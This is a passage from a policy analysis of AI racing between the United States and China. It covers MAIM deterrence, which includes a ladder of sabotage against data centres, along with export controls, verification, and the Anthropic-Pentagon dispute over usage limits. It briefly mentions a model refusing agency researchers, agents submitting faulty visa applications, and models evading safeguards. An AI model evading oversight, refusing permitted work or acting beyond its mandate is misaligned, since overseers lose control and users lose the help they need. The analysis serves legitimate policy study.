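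The result changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose that uncertainty is low, the winner takes all, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races. Until C reaches about 3.6, the trailing state prefers to race if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If C is 2, the leader therefore pauses and the other state races. The overall risk of catastrophe is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

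This is relevant to the commission's advice because the United States has far more AI compute than China. On this model, it therefore has less reason to race than a country that is level with its rival or behind. But an American pause might not persuade China to hold back.

The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that the states choose only once, that the race ends when one of them succeeds, and that neither can attack the other. Roussel and colleagues also argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite opinion polls, warnings from scientists, and the safety institutes that governments founded from 2023 onwards. These are weak evidence of what the people who would order a race believe today. Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would follow human intentions.

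Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the papers against racing, and two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Agreement among the papers therefore adds little independent support, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### What if the rival races anyway?

People who favour racing object that if one side holds back, the other may not. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote in October 2025 that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Most opponents of racing want both the United States and China to hold back, but the objection still matters because either could break its word.

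Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no government can ever be certain its rival will race regardless, because its own conduct affects the rival's. For example, a state that announces a Manhattan Project for AI gives its rival a reason to start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a state should race if it did have that certainty.

In the illustration, suppose d is 0.4 and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of racing whatever the state does. Racing then has an expected value of 0.51 and caution 0.47, so racing is slightly better. But if the state's decision to race raises the rival's chance of racing from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected value of racing falls to 0.44 and caution becomes the better choice. The commission's recommendation is therefore much easier to defend if China has already decided to race, and the public evidence suggests that it hasn't.

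A government has an option between racing and trusting its rival blindly. It can promise to hold back for as long as the rival does, which Katzke and Futerman suggest as a way to build confidence, and prepare to speed up if the rival stops holding back. This depends on noticing the change in time, so much of the dispute is about whether states can verify each other's restraint.

A state can also reduce the danger without an agreement, by giving its rival better safety methods. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about coded locks for nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to AI, because no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

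If sharing cut d from 0.4 to 0.1 in the illustration, racing while the other state stayed cautious would become attractive again, so mutual caution would no longer be stable. Two states that already trusted each other would fall from 0.70 to 0.63, but two that were already racing would gain far more than that, rising from 0.42 to 0.63.

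## Can rival states deter, sabotage or limit each other's AI projects?

A state that does not trust its rival to show restraint can threaten to sabotage a dangerous project, cut off the supply of chips, or negotiate limits that both sides can check. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and in September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks. Neither is publicly known to have threatened the other's data centres to stop an AI project, and they have not agreed to limit compute.

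### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known plan for deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which won the Thunderforge contract. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. Rivals have a reason to act first because a superintelligence would endanger them whether or not its owner kept control of it.

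"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would act to stop an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without people. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a human. Rivals would respond in steps, starting with the least violent.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read a developer's internal messages or hack its employees' phones |
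| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoil a training run, steal the weights, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Delete code, or openly attack the computers of a data centre or power plant |
| Physical attack | Strike a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Strike many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

The authors think cyberattacks would usually be enough. The results of a training run are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so engineers might blame a sabotaged run on bad luck.

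Hendrycks and colleagues also claim that MAIM already describes the present situation. They argue that most AI companies are easy to spy on and that nobody can defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. A state that understands this must expect to lose any project that frightens its rivals, even without a treaty.

This is more convincing as a description of what states could do than of how they behave. The leading American AI companies openly aim for AGI or superintelligence, and they continue to work towards it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt to frontier AI development, asks why export controls are visible today but threats and sabotage are not. Some sabotage may be happening covertly, but it can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Leaders may also not yet believe that superintelligence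 is near, in which case deterrence would begin only when they changed their minds.

### Seeing the project in time

A state has to notice a rival's dangerous AI project before it can stop the project. Jason Ross Arnold considers the difficulty of noticing to be the deterrence plan's main weakness in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but they can easily miss the algorithms that progress also depends on. In January 2025 China's DeepSeek surprised American officials and developers with R1, a model it had built with much less hardware than its American competitors used.

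Arnold describes two errors American analysts could make. They might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was rushing towards superintelligence, or they might miss a new kind of model that really did put China ahead. Chinese spies also have a lot to watch, because at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites. Spying for reassurance looks the same as spying to catch up, and the target may respond by hiding more.

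False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90 per cent of real cases and 10 per cent of harmless ones. An alarm would then be right only about a third of the time.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but mistakes do more harm under a policy of sabotaging projects on suspicion. The lower steps of the escalation ladder limit the damage, because an unsure government can keep spying instead of attacking if it believes it has time.

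### Deciding which step is intolerable

Deterrence usually needs a red line, a step that the other side knows it must not take. MIRI says that a state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and that its rival must be able to see when it does. MIRI argues that fully automated AI research is a poor red line because it comes so late that a rival might have very little time between noticing it and facing a weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear forces.

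The line is also easy to approach gradually. If a company hands over 60 per cent of its research to AI, then 70 and then 80, no single increase seems worth a confrontation. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research, so a rival can't forbid one improvement without forbidding the other. After training, developers can extend a model's abilities further by giving it new tools, and even they often can't predict the results.

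Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which leaves time to respond. They add that a red line need not be exact to deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold.

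That example only partly helps them. A government can see when its own power grid has failed, even if its rival doesn't know how it will respond. But if the forbidden act is automated research, the government may not know whether it has taken place.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that nobody can monitor until the inspections exist. It proposes earlier red lines, such as making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in data centres to train a frontier model. Outsiders can see those steps much more easily, but forbidding them would mean giving up many of AI's benefits.

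### Stopping the project

Sabotage may only slow a determined state. Developers watch a training run closely and save copies of the model as they go, so they can return to the last good copy. Attacks that damage hardware rarely reach all of it. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. In the simulated crises MIRI draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. There were few games, though, and real operations might be more or less effective.

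Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three researchers at RAND. The RAND researchers argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its project voluntarily, because it loses the project either way.

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable sabotage would have to be to deter a project. Suppose the project costs 1 unit, success would be worth 50, and sabotage stops the project with probability *p*. Going ahead is worth 50(1 − *p*) − 1 on average, which is positive as long as *p* is below 98 per cent. If the rival also inflicts 50 units of damage on the state's economy whenever it stops the project, the average value falls to 50(1 − *p*) − 1 − 50*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 49 per cent.

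Adding punishment makes deterrence much easier, but it means attacking targets unrelated to AI. MIRI expects MAIM to drift toward punishment and become more dangerous. It also notes that leaders are often cautious, so a high chance of losing a huge investment might deter them even when the average outcome still favours going ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM could be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research. If it kept hardening its project and refusing to negotiate, its rivals would learn more about its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can replace mutual threats with verification. Sabotage that only slows a project down could be enough for that.

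### Avoiding a war

The RAND researchers call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that seeking total dominance is the coercive act, and that sabotaging such an attempt is self-defence. Each government would probably claim self-defence. Arnold describes how a state that expects an attack on its project may attack first, and how its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier.

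Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. That campaign began with covert sabotage, moved to air strikes on nuclear sites in June 2025, and was followed by open war in February 2026. The war had other causes too, but the sequence does not suggest that milder steps reliably make harsher ones unnecessary. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

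Two of these RAND critics, Mazarr and Mueller, would rather give states less to fear from an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure resilient enough to keep working through an attack, as the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry partly by protecting their forces. MAIM, by contrast, works only while each side's projects remain vulnerable.

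The Pentagon's AI Arsenal plan, which includes several hardened data centres, would fit Frelinger and Mueller's approach better than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. The latter want formal understandings against fortifying large AI projects, because even a rumour of fortification could suggest that a state was preparing a bid for dominance. The Pentagon may just want its planners to keep working during a war, but to other states this would look much the same as preparing such a bid.

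### Data centres as military targets

A very large cluster is hard to hide because it takes up a lot of land, gives off a lot of heat, and needs power lines or its own turbines. Epoch AI can track the construction of such sites from public evidence, so a foreign intelligence service can too.

An attacker can stop a cluster without destroying its chips by cutting off its power or cooling, and large transformers can take years to replace. Rebuilding a whole site would take at least a year at the recent pace. Colossus 2 took about 16 months to go from land clearing to 946 MW. The owner would also need new chips, and according to Hendrycks and Khoja, powerful states could block the chip supply chain for months or years.

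In early March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The company reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from fighting the fires. The attacks confirm that drones can put a commercial data centre out of service without levelling it, although these were ordinary cloud sites and the damage does not establish that anyone was trying to set back an AI project. The planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be within range of the same weapons.

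Destroying a few sites would do much more to stop training than to stop a state from using the models it already has. The five largest sites, all in the United States, have at most a third of the world's AI compute. Losing them would halt the biggest training runs for a time, but the remaining chips could still run many copies of a finished model. An enemy would find it very hard to destroy all of China's many small data centres.

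Companies can also spread a training run over several sites, which makes a single strike less effective. This requires new software and fast links between the sites, and it wastes some computing power while chips wait for data from distant sites.

The other way to protect a data centre is to build it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A site like Colossus 2 would take four to seven years. If the largest sites kept doubling in capacity every seven months, a bunker designed to match today's largest and finished in four years would have about 1 per cent of the capacity of the largest site at that time. It would also be hard to expand, and spies could tamper with it during construction.

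Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. But companies mostly choose sites where they can get electricity quickly, and Colossus 2 is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people. A strike there could easily kill civilians, which would make an attack less likely but would also make any attack a much worse escalation.

### Limits on chips

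Export controls slow a rival's AI projects without an attack. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to sell chips above certain performance limits to China. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The US separately restricts sales of the machines China would need to make such chips itself, and the Netherlands and Japan have partly matched those controls.

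The American limits on chip sales to China have changed several times. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government receiving a quarter of the revenue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report from 21 November, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump suggested that week that China might be able to buy the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

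The H200 is a significant concession. It is about as fast as an H100 but has much more memory. The extra memory helps most with running trained models on long documents, which is the work a military staff would need. A million H200s would more than double the roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents that China officially reported in mid-2025. But Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few, as they tried to build up their own chip industry.

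Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule against this. Head Topics reports that sellers now need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. A rule on shipments does not by itself remove chips already in those countries, and a Chinese company could try to rent chips in another country. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

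Nobody can measure chip smuggling well. Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 were mostly H100s or similar chips, they would equal about a sixth of the official Chinese total for mid-2025. The range is too wide to support firm conclusions, but 140,000 chips would be enough for a very large cluster.

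US controls on advanced chips have probably held China back. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban, not a lack of money. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", though he has reason to present the policy as a success. The controls' contribution to the American lead is harder to estimate, because American companies were already spending far more. DeepSeek's R1 suggests that a shortage of chips pushes engineers to use them more efficiently.

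Export controls may make the rivalry worse. They give Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia. They also make it easier for Beijing to believe that Washington is racing, since slowing a rival is part of racing. And if China no longer depends on Taiwanese factories for its best chips, it has less to lose from a war that shuts those factories down.

The opposite argument is that without controls China would be closer to the United States, and a close race gives both sides more reason to cut corners. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead can make pausing sensible for the leader. Controls could therefore reduce the danger if Washington used the lead to slow down. But Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead, which he sees as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

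### What outsiders could check

A treaty on AI would be easiest to verify if it limited things satellites can see, such as the number, size and electrical power of data centres. An outside estimate of a site's computing capacity is often right to within a factor of 1.4, so it would reveal a site at ten times the limit but not one 20 per cent over it.

Satellite images cannot show what the chips are doing. If two states agreed that no training run could use more than 10²⁷ operations, Colossus 2 could reach that limit in a little over five days at its peak August speed, or in about two weeks at 40 per cent of that peak. Inspectors who came once a month could miss the whole run, so they would need equipment that stayed on site and recorded how the chips were being used.

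Cameras designed to reveal tampering could confirm that declared chips remain in the building, as they already do for nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose licensing every advanced chip, having inspectors compare the chips on site with the records, and having officials witness the disposal of old ones. Otherwise an owner could declare chips broken and move them to a secret cluster.

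Chips could also report where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. A signal can't travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. If the server is in Singapore, a reply from a chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds, so the chip could not pass for one in Singapore. The chip has to sign each reply with a secret key that nobody can copy, or a smuggler could take the chip to Shanghai and leave a copy of the key in Singapore to sign the replies.

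Location checks could track Nvidia's chips, perhaps with only a software update. They would not track chips that China makes for itself unless China agreed to add the feature. The more export controls push China towards its own chips, the less American officials will learn from sales records and location checks.

Inspectors would also see military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the facility complies with the agreement. They call this idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI system.

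Even a perfectly verified limit would weaken over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a training run at the limit would achieve what had needed eight times as much compute at the start. The states would have to keep lowering the limit and negotiate each reduction.

### The US-China dialogue

The two governments are still far from such an agreement. After President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a further exchange due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The main difference is that Washington's text uses "super intelligence" where Beijing's uses "AI". Neither text sets limits on models, chips or data centres.

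According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Either side should also be able to warn the other directly about a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

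Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This would go further than the two countries' 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the published Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

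A state could also easily keep a promise of human involvement without changing much. People approved the targets on the first day of the Iran war, including the school in Minab. Neither side could check from outside whether the other's officers had made a decision or simply accepted what the software proposed.

The incident channel could be more useful if the governments can agree on what to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for alerting each other. He suggests that one reason for an alert could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. If an American AI agent broke into Chinese computers by accident, a quick warning might keep Beijing from mistaking it for sabotage. But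 the government sending the warning would have to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

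## Who has the final say when a private company builds the system?

Even if a government keeps its AI out of foreign rivals' hands, the company that built it may limit how the military uses it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models without two such limits, and the Trump administration tried to shut the company out of government and defence work. By early December two courts had reached conflicting decisions and the Pentagon had signed agreements with eight other companies, but outsiders could not tell how much the Pentagon still relied on Claude.

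### The dispute over two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic made a separate version for them, Claude Gov, and its terms permitted much of what Anthropic's commercial terms forbade, including offensive cyber operations. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that the Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security risk. With the limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

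In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff and contractors. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The court later observed that one threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

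Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and American forces fought it with Claude still running inside the Maven targeting system. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close".

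### What each side argued

The Pentagon bases its case on democratic authority. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that bind him. If a supplier can add its own restrictions, its executives decide which lawful orders the military can carry out. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) quotes Michael's view that the military's rules cannot be "in the hands of one private company".

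This argument holds even if the company's limits are reasonable. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor autonomous weapons without human involvement. But a company that insists on two limits this year could add more next year, and a commander can't stop mid-battle to ask a supplier how it interprets the contract. Michael told the California court that in December 2025 Anthropic suggested the Pentagon would have to call it in real time for an exception.

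Anthropic did not claim a right to approve operations, and Amodei said publicly that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Part of his argument was that Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, knew how it failed, and did not believe it could yet fight autonomously without unacceptable mistakes. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. For example, American agencies can already buy phone-location records from data brokers, and an AI system could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people, so a promise to stay within the law would protect citizens less than it seems to.

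The limits were also open to dispute. Pentagon policy allows some autonomous weapons after senior officials review them, and the two sides could easily have disagreed about when analysing purchased data becomes mass surveillance. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to resist the terms, even though they banned things it said it did not want.

Anthropic's best point is that a supplier may decide what it sells. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and Hegseth said there were many others. If so, the government could have fought as it wished without Anthropic's involvement. The argument weakens as the number of capable suppliers falls. If only three companies could build a frontier model and all three insisted on the same limits, their refusals would amount to a veto, unless the government could build a model itself.

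### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had made the designations under two laws. A 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may do so. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March.

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. It held that the administration had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

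The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, deferred more to the government. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

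According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. It also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation. The two courts disagreed on this point. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority did not require malice, while the dissenting judge would have.

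The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. This appears to be a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. One such incident is weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse during a battle, though the Pentagon's general worry is reasonable. If a model refuses one in a thousand requests of a certain kind, a test with 500 of them has a 61 per cent chance of finding no refusals. A campaign that made 50,000 such requests would get about 50 refusals. Testers would need about 3,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. But this difficulty applies to every company's models, so it supports much more testing and gives little reason to exclude one company.

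The California injunction still blocks the wider ban, but FASCSA allows the Pentagon to order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from its contracts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the same power against other domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief from 17 former officials, who feared that companies would stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them excluded. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive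 Panels Before*, expects the full court to grant one because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

### How hard was Claude to replace?

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". Having eight suppliers did not guarantee that it could replace Claude quickly. The Pentagon's own deadline for ending all work with Anthropic was 30 September, but Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement. They cite reports that the military was relying more on OpenAI's models but was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Some of those reports date from March, only weeks after the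 ban, so they are better evidence of a slow start than of failure by autumn.

Replacing a model takes time even when the new one is better. Staff write instructions and build agents around how a particular model behaves, then test the results. A new model may handle those instructions incorrectly or use the software tools differently, so much of the testing has to start again. Claude also ran inside other companies' products, including Palantir's Maven. Palantir developed Maven with public money, owns it and licenses it to the military, so the Pentagon needs Palantir's help to change the models inside it.

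The government also still wanted Anthropic's newest models, which gave it a strong reason not to ruin the company. In April, according to news reports cited in the California ruling, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. Amodei and White House officials discussed further cooperation that month.

### What a supplier can still do

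A supplier's power depends heavily on who runs the model. If the supplier hosts it, the government sends requests to the supplier's computers and receives answers. If the government holds the weights and runs them on its own hardware, the supplier loses several of its means of control.

| Lever | Company hosts the model | Government runs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Shape what the model will do | Remain, unless the government retrains the model |
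| Refusals | Come from training and from live filters | Filters go, trained refusals remain |
| Updates | Company can change the model at any time | Company can only withhold or shape the next version |
| Hosting | Company can cut off access | Disappears |
| Contract terms | Company can look for breaches | Still binding, but breaches are hard to see |
| Staff | Can stop running the service | Can stop supporting and improving the model |

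The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude Gov, change a deployed model or shut one down. Monitoring software gave requests a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means to enforce the two disputed limits. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, and could then have sued or declined to supply the next model.

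Control also depends on who owns the hardware. When the military runs a model on a rented cloud, the cloud company can switch it off, even if the model's developer can't.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to send updates as influence. The California court, however, found that nobody can patch a Claude model like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. Anthropic therefore can't secretly change a model during an operation, but it decides what the next one is like.

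Training is the form of company control that best survives a move to government hardware, but it too is weaker when the government holds the weights. Researchers have shown that a little further training can remove most refusals from published models. To do this, a government would need engineers who could retrain the model without damaging its other abilities, and the right to modify the weights. It might also remove refusals it would later want, such as a refusal to help a rogue employee.

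Employees can also pressure a company into giving up military work. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, the programme that led to the present system, after thousands of its staff protested. Palantir soon took over, so the work continued. Staff at today's AI companies would have more effect only if their skills were harder to replace.

### What a government can do

The Pentagon's simplest means of control is its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Such a clause removes the supplier's right to object, but a model can still refuse because of its training, so the Pentagon would also need a contractual right to have refusals fixed quickly. The government's own lawyers normally decide what counts as "lawful", at least until a court disagrees.

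Having a choice of suppliers gives the Pentagon more bargaining power if it spends the money to keep the alternatives ready. To do that, it has to run at least two models on the same tasks in peacetime and keep its data in a form that each can use. Toh and Mullins think the military may find its data platforms as hard to replace as its models.

The designation was a poor way to obtain Claude, because excluding Anthropic left the Pentagon with less access to it than before. It punished Anthropic and warned other companies, but it was mainly useful as a threat, and Anthropic did not give in.

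The Defense Production Act could force a company to give the Pentagon priority on its computing clusters in an emergency, even without an agreement. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defence and fill them before other orders. The act fits computing time well because cloud companies already sell it, and the government would only be moving ahead of other customers.

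Using it to remove a model's limits is legally much harder. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that it had never sold Claude without the two limits, and that they were part of its regular terms. The government could answer that it wanted the same weights, and that "terms of sale" means things like price and delivery, not a supplier's views on war. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts did not have to decide. Even if the government won, it could compel Anthropic to hand over a finished model far more easily than it could compel researchers to train a good new one.

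### The accord, the force and the Senate bill

The measures of autumn 2026 mostly concern model safety and give the government no new right to use the models. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee review compliance. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but no court can enforce them.

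On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now calls "super intelligence" whether or not it exceeds human ability. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. Its report is due within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027.

The force's first move was to tell AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton was considering making such reports mandatory. He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests, and said the government had told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites.

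On 3 December the force met the accord's signatories and set dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire auditors and announce how their controls will work. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards in place, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting. This is quick for a voluntary scheme, but so far the companies have only made promises, and they choose and pay their own auditors.

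A Senate bill would go further for companies that supply the military. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the proposal from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, which would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to disclose who has access to their models' weights and training, and any known cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would have to report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours, and serious flaws or worrying behaviour within seven days. Every 90 days they would have to certify that their information was still correct.

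The Pentagon would then know more about what it buys, which would help most in the areas where it is weakest. If the bill had been law in 2025, Michael might have had better evidence about Claude's reliability than one agency's complaint. But the bill would not have settled whether Anthropic could refuse, and the Pentagon would still have needed experts who could tell whether a company's report was complete.

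### Three ways to own the system

A government can buy access to a company's service, run company models on its own clusters, or build the system itself. The AI Arsenal would be a large step towards the second option.

| Question | Buying access | Company models on government clusters | Single state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse? | The company, at any time | The company, when the government wants a new model | Officials and project staff |
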